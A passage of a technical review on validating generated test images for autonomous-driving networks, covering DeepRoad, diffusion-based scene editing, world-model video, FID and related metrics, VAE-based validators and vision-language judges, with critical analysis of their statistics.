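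2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, reduces these features to three numbers per image.
3. The module measures the distance from the image to 600 randomly chosen training images and averages the 100 smallest distances.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the module rejects the image.

With a threshold of 2.5, DeepRoad rejected 100% of real rainy images, 85% of real snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones. Zhang and colleagues call this effective, but a car that rejected a fifth of its images in fine weather would be close to useless. They also suggested the threshold after looking at the same distances they then used to report its performance.

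It is also unclear whether the module detects weather. The sunny test images come from the same Udacity dataset as the training images, while the rainy and snowy ones come from YouTube, with different cameras, cars and roads. A module that only recognised Udacity footage would produce similar results. Testing DeepRoad's module on sunny YouTube footage would have settled this.

The two modules also treat bad weather in conflicting ways. The first counts an inconsistency when the network steers differently in heavy snow than in sunshine, while the second classes most real snow as invalid and prevents the network from steering in it. All 33,805 Udacity training images show sunshine, so the weather in the first module's tests is outside the domain as the second module defines it. If a car ran the steering network with the validator at a threshold of 2.5, the network would never steer in rain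 like that in the video, so its rain inconsistencies would not affect how the car drives.

One can read the modules as complementary, since the first finds weather in which the network is unreliable and the second keeps a car from relying on it there. Zhang and colleagues lend this some support when they say that a network might go wrong on a snow-covered road because the lane markings it follows have disappeared. But on that reading, an inconsistency shows where the network shouldn't be used, and it is an error only if the network was supposed to handle snow. Only an ODD could settle that, and these networks have none. If an ODD did include snow, the validator's refusals in snow would also count as failures.

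Zhang and colleagues ran the validator only on real images, to be sure that the inputs were authentic. Running it on the GAN's images too would have been informative whatever the result. If it had rejected the synthetic snow, DeepRoad's first module would have been testing networks on images that its second module classifies as invalid. If it had accepted the synthetic snow while rejecting real snow, the two would differ in some way that VGGNet can detect. That difference might only be the Udacity road and camera, which the GAN is supposed to preserve, so acceptance would be a good reason to look more closely at the synthetic snow but would not prove that it was unrealistic.

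### What came after UNIT

Later work dealt with several of these problems separately. UNIT's successor, MUNIT, gives each picture one code for content and another for style. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that a user can then combine the same content with different style codes to get several versions of one scene. It also notes that UNIT works well only if the two sets of pictures have similar patterns, which may not be true of pictures from a few highway drives and a single snowy morning.

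To reduce flicker, Park and colleagues shift the previous translated frame along the original video's optical flow and blend it with the new one. They also penalise changes of content. This cut the difference between neighbouring frames from 0.002017 to 0.000437, still above the original video's 0.000264. A segmentation network labelled 77% of the pixels correctly, up from 65% with CycleGAN. Smoothing CycleGAN's output afterwards removed more than half of the flicker but did not improve the labelling accuracy, so reduced flicker does not prove that the scene's content was preserved. More recent tests of driving systems have used diffusion models, as in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024).

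## Images edited by diffusion models and checks that the scene is preserved

DeepRoad needed a collection of snowy pictures and a newly trained generator to add snow to images. A pretrained diffusion model needs only a picture and a written description, because its training data already included dust storms, forests and night streets. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, by Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella, compares three ways of using such models. Their program intercepts a simulated car's camera images, edits them and passes them to the driving system, while the simulator continues to compute the car's motion.

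### Instructions, masks and edges

The three strategies differ in what guides the 30 steps in which the diffusion model removes noise.

Instruction-editing gives the model the original image *i* and a command *c*, such as "change season to autumn". InstructPix2Pix, the model they used, predicts the noise three times at each step: with no guidance, with the image alone, and with both image and command. It then combines the predictions:

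$$\hat e = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[e(i,\varnothing) - e(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(i,c) - e(i,\varnothing)].$$

A larger $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the original image, but if $s_I$ is too high, the edit hardly shows. A larger $s_T$ makes the result follow the command more closely, but if $s_T$ is too high, the road loses its shape. The chosen values are $s_I = 2$ and $s_T = 10$. At any setting, the model may change every pixel, including those of the road.

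Inpainting protects the road with a mask *m*, which is 1 on road pixels and 0 elsewhere:

$$\tau(i) = m \cdot i + (1-m)\cdot g,$$

where *g* is what the model paints. The simulator knows exactly which pixels show road, so the mask is perfect and the road can't move. It can't change in appearance either. At night it stays as bright as by day, and in a dust storm it stays clean.

Inpainting with refinement is meant to fix this mismatch. It adds noise to the whole inpainted picture, to a level of 50%. A second model, ControlNet, then removes the noise, guided by a text prompt and a map of the edges in the original image. This step can darken the road and blend it with its surroundings, but only the edge map now keeps the road in place.

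They listed 52 conditions, from fog and dusk to Tokyo and Morocco. They left out rain and snow because a slippery road may require different steering even if its shape is the same, so their relation is more conservative than DeepRoad's. However, they kept "winter", and a model prompted with "winter" may well add snow.

### Comparing the road before and after

Diffusion models sometimes widen a road or add a junction when they edit an image. To catch this, Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella run a segmentation network on the original and edited images and compare the two road masks with a similarity score called OC-TSS. A score of 1 means the masks are equivalent, and they reject any edited image that scores below 0.9. They chose that threshold by scoring 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns against each other and inspecting examples. The check rejected about 48% of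 instruction-edited images, 12% of refined ones and less than 1% of inpainted ones.

They then showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether both showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejects | 16 | 20 |

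The paper reports that the validator wrongly accepted 3% of all 87 pairs and wrongly discarded 18%. Testers need to know the share of accepted images that are invalid, which is 3 of 51, or about 6%. With so few pairs, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. Of the 36 rejected images, 16 (44%) were valid. People also failed to agree on 18 of the 54 rejected pairs but on only 3 of the accepted ones, so the validator's rejections include many borderline cases.

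### What a road mask can miss

A road mask has only two classes, road and background, so it stays the same if the generator erases a lane marking or moves it half a metre. A lane-keeping network may depend on that marking.

The part of the image that shows where the road bends is also very small. Intersection over union, a common overlap score, can stand in for OC-TSS here. It divides the area that is road in both masks by the area that is road in at least one. On a flat, straight road visible from 5 m ahead, the part beyond a distance *d* fills about $(5/d)^2$ of the road's pixels, so everything beyond 25 m fills 4%. If the generator bends that part so sharply that it no longer overlaps the original, the score is still 96/104, or 0.92. The image passes, even though a car at 50 km/h would reach the false bend in less than two seconds.

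Masks also record where an object is but not its state. This matters for the study's second experiment, which tested the driving system InterFuser in the CARLA simulator. In that experiment, the validator also compared the masks of pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions in ten scenarios without edits, but with edits it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. If an edit turns a red light green, the mask stays the same, and a car that drives on has read the image correctly. The pixels of the lights were protected during inpainting, but the faster network used during live driving redraws the whole image, and the study reports no check of the colours. The lights in those 25 cases should be inspected before the cases are called defects.

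### Which edits made the cars fail

The main experiment used four lane-keeping networks in the Udacity simulator and nine conditions. Diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames may look very different. Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella therefore trained a CycleGAN to imitate each combination of strategy and condition, using 2,000 pairs of images for each. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthens a test run by only 2%.

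The 108 runs produced 600 failures (collisions or lane departures). The simulator's own weather and time-of-day settings produced 31, but the paper does not state how many runs that took, so the failure rates cannot be compared.

| Strategy | What happens to the road | Rejected by the validator | Failures in 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | may change freely | 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | stays exactly the same | under 1% | 97 |
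| Inpainting with refinement | may change within its edges | 12% | 92 |

Instruction-editing accounts for more than two thirds of the failures, but people also found its images the least realistic. Participants rated 18 accepted images per strategy from 1 to 5. They rated both kinds of inpainting moderately higher than instruction-editing, and inpainting with refinement slightly higher than plain inpainting. The researchers acknowledge that the less realistic images may mislead the driving systems. They also found that instruction-editing moved images much further from the training data than the other two strategies did. Its failures may therefore reflect harder conditions, worse images or both.

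Three of the nine conditions (sunny, summer and afternoon) hardly differ from the training data, so they come close to a control for the effect of editing itself, which DeepRoad lacked. They caused 69 of the 600 failures. Most failures therefore needed a real change in conditions, but the editing process alone can also cause some.

People judged images from the diffusion models, but the cars' driving systems received CycleGAN imitations of those images. The study does not report measuring flicker in the imitations, although CycleGANs are prone to it when they translate video frame by frame.

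### From a caption to a new image

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, let a language model decide what to change. The process has five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the image, for example as "a gray car driving down a foggy street".
2. A language model receives the caption and the task of the system under test, and names the details that can change without changing the correct answer. Here they might be the car's colour and the fog.
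3. It proposes alternatives, such as red for gray and snowy for foggy.
4. It rewrites the caption. Simple word replacement won't do, since swapping "tundra" for "desert" could leave a desert covered in snow.
5. ControlNet generates an image from the new caption and the edges of the original.

Only the edges and the caption reach the generator, so it has to invent every colour and texture that the caption doesn't mention.

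They first applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Human judges found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen results (99.7%) still showed the original class. In a second sample of 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, only 82.7% were valid. The second figure matters more to testers because they look at failures.

The two figures are also inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the generated images. If 17.3% of the misclassified images were invalid, then at least 9% of all generated images were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should contain about 28 invalid images instead of 1. The study used two types of question, which may explain part of the difference, but the 99.7% figure is probably still too high.

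Even when a generated image is valid, a classifier may get it wrong because it is bad at generated images, as the researchers acknowledge. The three classifiers tested got 47% of the generated images wrong on average, compared with 3.1% of the original test images. Generating images from the unchanged captions would show how much of the increase comes from the generator.

The driving evaluation used SHIFT, a set of computer-generated street scenes, and judges assessed whether the important objects were still there after editing. On the images where judges agreed, the road remained in 98.9%, vehicles in all 24 and pedestrians in 11 of 13 (84.6%). The pedestrian sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

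A segmentation network's accuracy then fell on the generated scenes, from 99% to 90% on roads, from 97% to 87% on vehicles and from 97% to 38% on pavements, and it misclassified 34% more pedestrians. These figures were calculated on the assumption that every pixel keeps its original label. The judges checked only that objects were present, not that their outlines matched, and nobody asked them about pavements. An edge map shows where a pavement ends but not what it is made of, so the generator may have painted grass or asphalt there. If so, the network's correct predictions were counted as errors. People missing from the generated scenes could likewise explain much of the increase in misclassified pedestrians.

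Image generators have improved since these experiments. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) is a set of altered driving scenes made with a Gemini 3 image model. Human raters gave 228 of 250 images (91%) a median of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility, slightly below the result for real images. The images had already passed a review, so the 91% does not measure how often the model succeeds unaided.

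### Images made to satisfy a requirement

The strategies so far start from an image and are meant to leave its correct output unchanged. In RBT4DNN, Mozumder and colleagues start from a written requirement of the form "if *p*, then the network shall *q*", and generate images for which *p* holds. An image is valid if it satisfies the precondition *p*, which replaces the applicability condition *V*. There is no source input, so strictly speaking this is a related method and not metamorphic testing.

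When prompted with the precondition, a general image model drew cars driving the wrong way and changed the height of the camera. The model Flux was therefore fine-tuned separately for each requirement. For driving, the training images came from CARLA, whose scenes can be described as graphs of objects and relations, such as "car 17 is in lane 2". A program searched the graphs for scenes that satisfied the precondition, and Flux was trained on images of those scenes with the precondition as their caption.

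Across three datasets, trained classifiers labeled 91.9% of the generated images as meeting their preconditions. For driving, the average was 82.3%, with rates for individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. The classifiers correctly labeled only about 95% of real held-out driving images that satisfied the preconditions.

An average can mislead, as shown by the requirement that the network accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. About 11% of the tests failed, and the researchers inspected 30 of the failures. All 30 images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The paper gives a false positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, measured over all tests, but the rate among the inspected failures is 100%.

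They traced the problem to training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, which had probably made the model less precise about distance. After they removed those images, only 1 of 1,000 tests failed, and the image in that test also violated the precondition.

An image can also meet a precondition that is itself badly written. Another requirement says that the network shall decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. Many tests failed on images where the red light was far down the road. A sensible driver would also violate the requirement as written. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a limit such as "within 25 meters".

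*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a source image on which the network meets the requirement and changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the car in front. Its search for failures then assumes that the edited image still satisfies the precondition. This assumption is safe for a change of colour but less safe for replacing a car with a truck, because the truck may end up at a different distance.

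### Driving video models

Some networks, such as Chauffeur, use many frames at once, so the follow-up input has to be a video without flicker. Since 2024 researchers have increasingly used driving world models, which are generative models trained on driving video.

*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a model to change the weather in a recorded clip. Matched clips of the same drive in sun and rain hardly exist, so the method creates pairs from real videos of bad weather. An image editor clears up the first frame, and a second video model carries the clear look through the rest. The main model then learns to turn the artificial clear clip back into the real bad-weather one, so it learns rain from real recordings, including spray from tyres and the movement of wipers.

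The model was trained on 2-second clips but can generate more than 100 frames, or 4 seconds, and can extend a video from its own earlier frames. It scored 0.91 for consistency between neighbouring frames, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for four rival programs. Such a score is based on general features of whole frames, so it would probably change little if a distant car slid slowly sideways.

Faults of that kind are common in generated driving video. *ConsisDrive* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes objects that change appearance or even category from frame to frame. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) shows a distant car drifting, a parked car changing shape and objects passing through each other. It reduces these faults with further training. In *ZYT-World* (2026), vehicles and lanes stay visually stable for 6 seconds in rain, fog, snow and night sequences,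 but these are selected examples, not a statistical evaluation.

Models that generate future video, instead of translating a recording, pose a further problem for metamorphic testing. Two videos that start from the same frame, one in sun and one in rain, may show different roads, in which case the steering need not match. *X-World* (2026) proposes such a model for regression tests. It generates video for several cameras in response to the car's actions, so it is crucial that the video follows those actions accurately.

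In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested how well two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, follow planned manoeuvres. They gave each model 400 manoeuvres and used another network to recover the car's path from the generated video. Vista scored better for image quality but carried out only 33% of the manoeuvres, while Epona carried out 54%. The average position error stayed within half a lane width for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. Good-looking video is therefore weak evidence that the road and the car are where they should be, though newer models may do better.

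Errors can also build up when a model continues from its own output. *HelloWorld* (2026) trains on deliberately damaged earlier frames to make the model more robust to this. Nobody seems to know how often current models produce faults that would mislead a test. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way of accounting for such faults, leaves measuring their frequency to future work.

### One learned model certifying another

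Most of the checks above use one neural network to validate images made by another. This can still be useful, because networks with different training often make different mistakes, and the road validator's results matched human judgments on 68 of 87 pairs. But the validating network's mistakes may be related to those of the generator or the system under test.

Suppose a dust storm makes the road so hard to recognise that the segmentation network misses it. The masks of the original and edited images then differ, and the validator discards the edited image. But a steering network may well fail on the same image for the same reason, in which case the validator has removed a test that would have exposed a defect. Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella treat discarded valid images mainly as lost time, which is right only if those images are no harder than the ones that pass. The problem is worse if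 the system under test is also a segmentation network, because the validator then relies on the same task that it is meant to help test.

A generator can also learn to score well on the check used to train it. Ning and colleagues reward their model when SAM3, a segmentation network, finds lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the same places before and after translation. They report that the overlap, also measured with SAM3, rose from 0.54 to 0.69. The rise shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the scenes are better preserved, because the model may have learned to draw what SAM3 recognises. They also show examples whose edges match the originals more closely, which provides some independent support.

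The overlap score is hard to interpret. If a lane marking is 10 pixels wide and moves sideways by 2, the score falls to 8/12, or 0.67, the same as if the marking stays in place and snow hides a third of it. Ning and colleagues call the comparison between clear and bad weather unreliable, so they compute the reward on videos whose weather the model leaves mostly unchanged. The reward therefore doesn't directly test whether the scene is preserved when the model adds heavy snow.

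A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, rated the realism of the videos translated into bad weather at an average of 4.99 out of 5. An average this close to the maximum can't distinguish good videos from perfect ones. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.72 to 0.94 between the ratings of such models and those of humans, but these are for general image editing, not weather in driving scenes.

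Testers can measure a validator's errors without using another learned model. They could compare a road segmenter's output with the human labels in ACDC to see how well it works in real fog, snow and darkness, and so how many valid images it is likely to discard. They could also plant known errors in images that people have approved, such as a road shifted by 30 centimetres, an erased lane marking or a green light in place of a red one, and count how many the validator misses.

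## Automatic measures of realism and validity

A tester who has turned 1,000 clear photographs into snowy ones can measure how closely the set resembles real snowy photographs, or check each image separately. Researchers who build image generators usually report a measure of the set, which is reasonable for comparing generators. But a violation of a metamorphic relation comes from particular images, and a good score for the set is only weak evidence that those images are realistic.

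### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common measure of a set is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program computes it in three steps:

1. It runs every real and generated image through Inception, a network that learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and keeps 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before the class scores. These are the image's features.
2. For each set, it computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
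3. It treats both sets as bell-curve distributions with those means and covariances, and computes the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here *r* stands for real, *g* for generated, and Tr for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. A lower value is better. With a single feature, each covariance is just a squared standard deviation, so the second term becomes $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and the whole formula shrinks to

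$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2.$$

If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real set, and 6 and 1.5 in the generated set, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Suppose the feature is 1 for an image with a pedestrian and 0 for one without, and pedestrians appear in 100 of 1,000 real snowy photographs and in 100 of the tester's 1,000 clear ones. The real set has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the generator erases the pedestrians from ten images, the generated set has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of about 0.286, and the distance is about 0.0003. Erasing all the pedestrians would give a distance of 0.1, more than 300 times as much. Yet the ten follow-up images that lost their pedestrians already have the wrong expected output for a relation about braking.

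If the generator also adds a pedestrian to ten images that had none, the mean and standard deviation return to their original values. The distance is then zero, although 20 of the 1,000 images are wrong. Inception has no feature that detects pedestrians this reliably, but the full formula has the same weakness because it uses only the means and covariances of the two sets.

Starting from random noise, Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images until their features had the same mean and covariance as those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise to a person, but their FID is 24.7. Real photographs kept out of the reference set scored 58.6, which is nominally much worse.

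Small differences in FID can also be due to chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator 25 times with different random seeds and scored ten sets of images from each copy. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Dufour et al. advise treating any difference below about 1.3% as inconclusive, and a few missing pedestrians could easily change FID by less than that.

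### The feature network, the sample size and the reference set

FID depends on what its feature network responds to. That network, Inception, was trained to classify objects, so its features may not change much when a lane marking moves. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID rates faces from diffusion models lower than people do, and that it is sensitive to whether two sets contain the same mix of ImageNet classes. *TRIG* (2026) notes that the software used to shrink or compress the images can also change the score.

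For video, researchers compute the same distance with features from I3D, a network that recognises human actions. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) explains that this version barely penalises flicker as long as the individual frames look good. Using features from VideoMAE-v2 instead makes the distance more sensitive to flicker. A tester whose steering network uses optical flow should therefore not rely on the I3D version.

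FID depends on the number of images because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how the 2,048 features vary together, and the estimation error increases the measured distance between the sets. When Chen compared two separate sets of real photographs from the same collection, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. A score of 24 for synthetic snow could therefore mean perfect realism or a serious flaw, depending on the sample size. As a baseline, testers can split the real photographs in two and report the distance between the halves, using the same number of images per set as in the synthetic comparison.

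The choice of real photographs can reverse a ranking. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) compared several programs that add rain to street pictures. Against the rainy photographs in ACDC, a GAN called TPSeNCE scored 112 and their own program, CascadeRS, scored 123. Against RID, another collection of rainy photographs, TPSeNCE scored 114 and CascadeRS 98. They attribute the reversal to the raindrops on the lens in many ACDC pictures, which TPSeNCE had seen in training and CascadeRS does not draw. If so, the ACDC ranking is more relevant than the RID ranking only for a car whose camera collects drops.

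Differences in content can outweigh differences in quality. Lee and Kim studied a diffusion model whose FID gets worse with more denoising steps, even though an automatic rating of the individual pictures improves. They split the FID into contributions from separate directions in the feature space and found that two thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object. The extra steps had made the pictures simpler than the reference photographs, which raised the FID.

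In metamorphic testing, follow-up images keep the streets, traffic and camera of their source images, while the real snowy photographs they are compared with usually come from somewhere else. Even a perfect snow generator would then get a poor FID.

### Replacements for FID

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) drops the bell-curve assumption. It is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar the images are within each set and between the sets:

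$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{rr} + \bar k_{gg} - 2\,\bar k_{rg},$$

where $\bar k_{rr}$ is the average similarity between two different real images, $\bar k_{gg}$ the average between two generated ones, and $\bar k_{rg}$ the average between a real and a generated one. Unlike FID, the usual estimate does not become systematically larger in small samples. CMMD makes the same kind of comparison with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. According to *M3-Score* (2026), FID sometimes improves when somebody distorts the images, whereas CMMD behaves consistently.

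Chen points out that KID is also zero for any two sets whose features agree in their averages, spreads and third-order statistics, and that with 100 images per set it usually misses a moderate loss of variety. Chen's measure, ZID, combines six statistics and tests the result by shuffling the images between the two sets many times. It easily separated the noise images, which scored 17.2, from the held-out photographs, which scored 0.86. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes precision and recall, which separate the quality of the generated images from how well they cover the variety of real ones.

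These measures are better for comparing generators, but none would detect the swapped pedestrians, because none matches each follow-up image to its source image.

### Which metrics track the driving system

A metric is more useful to a tester if it predicts how the driving system will behave on the image. Few researchers examine whether metrics do this. Of the 235 studies surveyed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 report metrics from more than one of four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

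In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested 13 existing metrics directly. They used simulated images with real counterparts: 1,064 street scenes for a vehicle detector, and 197 frames from a small model car's indoor track for a lane-keeping network. To make the simulated images look more real, they used CycleGAN and pix2pix, a GAN that learns from matched examples. They saved each GAN at three stages of training, which gave them six translators per task. They then measured how far each system's errors, confidence and focus of attention differed from those on the real photographs, and correlated these differences with the metrics.

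For lane keeping, FID correlated with prediction error at 0.64 and with loss of confidence at 0.86. For vehicle detection, these correlations were only 0.24 and 0.21. KID correlated more strongly for vehicle detection, at 0.54 with prediction error and 0.86 with attention. Lambertenghi and Stocco conclude that every set-level metric correlates with some aspect of behaviour, but that the relationship does not carry over between the two tasks.

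Even that may be too generous. A set-level metric gives one number per translator, so each correlation appears to be based on six points. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the two values of 0.86 do.

There is far more data on metrics for single images. The table gives the range of their correlations with prediction error across the three training stages. Signs are set so that a positive correlation, the desired result, means that worse-rated images led to larger errors.

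| Metric | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Lanes, CycleGAN | Lanes, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (brightness, contrast and structure) | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.26 to −0.18 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| PSNR (pixel differences) | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Perceptual loss (features of a classifier) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
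| General segmentation score | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| OC-TSS (task-specific segmentation) | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

PSNR was among the better metrics for lane keeping with CycleGAN, but for vehicles with pix2pix, the images with the highest PSNR (the closest pixel match to the reference) led to the largest errors. A likely reason is that sky, trees and road fill most of a street image, so an image can score well even if its cars are badly drawn.

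The most consistent metric was OC-TSS, the forerunner of the road check for diffusion-edited images. Lambertenghi and Stocco fine-tuned a segmentation network for each task and compared only the class that mattered most, vehicles or road. When they included the other classes, the correlations mostly fell below 0.2. This is good evidence for checking the part of the image that the expected output depends on.

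OC-TSS is still a weak basis for accepting or rejecting a single image. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the errors, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. For the vehicle detector, the correlation between OC-TSS and attention errors was also slightly in the wrong direction for all six translators.

### Validators that try to reconstruct the image

Many automated validators take the in-distribution view of validity and use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small set of normal distributions, each with a mean and a variance. The decoder draws a number from each distribution and tries to rebuild the image from these numbers. Training improves the reconstructions while keeping each distribution close to the standard normal distribution. Because so few numbers have to describe the whole image, the VAE learns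 patterns common in its training images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly.

Dola and colleagues turned this into a validator called DAIV:

1. They train a VAE on the same data as the network under test. Its decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, from which they calculate how probable the original image is as a reconstruction.
2. They choose an anomaly dataset, whose images have the same size but show other things. For a classifier of animals, it might consist of photographs of cars.
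3. They compute the reconstruction probability for images from both datasets.
4. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly rejected valid images against wrongly accepted anomalies.
5. They reject any test image whose reconstruction probability is below that threshold.

On average, DAIV classed 42% of the images from three test generators as invalid, but that figure depends on the anomaly dataset used to set the threshold. Suppose a steering network was trained only on images of sunny roads. If the anomalies are photographs of kitchens, a low threshold is enough to separate them from the training images, and snowy roads may be classed as valid. If the anomalies are snowy roads, the procedure chooses a threshold that excludes them. The tester's choice of dataset then determines whether snow counts as valid, when this should depend on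 the operational design domain (ODD).

SelfOracle needs no anomaly dataset. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it to run in the car and warn of trouble ahead. It measures the reconstruction error as the average squared difference over all pixels and colours:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\big)^2,$$

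where *x* is the image, *x′* its reconstruction, *W* and *H* the width and height, and *C* the number of colour channels. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squares roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail to the right. SelfOracle fits such a curve to the errors on ordinary driving images. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the error that ordinary images exceed with that probability:

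$$\Pr(d > \theta) = \varepsilon.$$

With ε at 1%, SelfOracle rejects one ordinary image in a hundred, which at 20 frames per second means a false alarm every five seconds on average. At 0.01%, there is one about every eight minutes. Stocco and colleagues also use the trend over several frames, so that one odd frame matters less. In 72 simulated drives with rain, snow and darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead, and clearly outperformed DeepRoad's feature-distance check.

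The chosen rate controls only how many ordinary images the validator rejects, not how many invalid ones it accepts, and lowering ε to avoid false alarms lets more invalid images through. SelfOracle's success in the simulator also came from flagging bad weather as unfamiliar. This is useful in a warning system, but a validator that does the same will discard valid tests of bad weather.

### Why reconstruction error misjudges some images

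Averaging the reconstruction error over pixels gives large areas more weight than small ones, even when the small ones matter more. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 20 pixels of a 320 by 160 image, or 0.4% of it. If a generator distorts the pedestrian and the reconstruction is off by 50 brightness levels there, the average squared error rises by 2,500 × 0.004, or about 10. If the generator instead leaves the pedestrian intact and turns the trees along the road from green to orange, the change is harmless. But if the trees fill 40% of the image and the reconstruction is off by only 10 levels there, the error rises by 100 × 0.4 = 40, four times as much as for the distorted pedestrian.

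Erasing the pedestrian altogether can even lower the error, because the generator fills the gap with asphalt, which appears in every training image and is easy for the VAE to reconstruct. The error also does not measure whether the patches of an image make sense together, so a road that stops in the middle of a junction, or a car with its front half missing, may pass if it consists of familiar patches of asphalt, paint and sky.

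DAIV's version can be lenient in a different way. Its decoder predicts a large standard deviation where training images vary a lot, such as along the outlines of objects, so an error of a given size lowers the probability less there. A tester most needs precision at outlines if the relation concerns bounding boxes or the edge of the road.

Riccio and Tonella found that DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people on 78% of the images overall. The tools had difficulty with datasets rich in visual detail, and with simple images that people considered valid even though they looked different from the training data.

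### Combining metrics with a few human labels

One remedy is to learn from examples which combination of metrics indicates a valid image. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that inspects power lines with cameras. The company adds simulated Canadian snow to photographs from Korea, and some of the resulting images are so white that even an expert could not find a power-line fault in them.

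Their validator compares each follow-up image with its source image on 13 metrics, including reconstruction error and VIF, which Hu and colleagues used to measure how much visual information survives. A small classifier is trained on pairs that people have labelled, then labels the pairs for which its confidence is high. When only low-confidence pairs remain, a person labels a few of them and the program retrains the classifier. Average accuracy across the company's images and a public dataset was 97.0%.

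With the same amount of manual work, using several metrics improved average accuracy by 4.6% over VIF alone and by 15.0% over reconstruction error alone. Requesting human labels added another 7.5%. Because this validator compares follow-up images with their sources, it can in principle detect that a pedestrian has disappeared, if its metrics respond to the change. But most of the 13 metrics summarise the whole image, so the validator probably still handles small changes poorly.

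### Vision-language models as judges

Recent studies use vision-language models to judge validity. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, researchers at the company Advai used four generative image editors and two libraries of simple effects to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear photographs from ACDC. They gave three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each edited picture with its original, and instructed them to accept the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

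The jury accepted 95% of the pictures from the best editor, Qwen, but only 26% from the better of the two libraries. The libraries' simple effects came close to the generative editors only for fog, where both libraries exceeded 60%.

The judges agreed much more on the ranking of the editors than on individual pictures. Gemini accepted 44% of all edited pictures, GPT-4o 72% and Claude 76%. Gemini also accepted 99% of real bad-weather photographs, more than either of the others, so its low rate on edited pictures was not simply due to general strictness. Gemini rejected 15% of Qwen's pictures, while the other two rejected almost none. The estimated number of invalid pictures among these therefore depends heavily on the judge, and the study has no human labels to check the estimates against.

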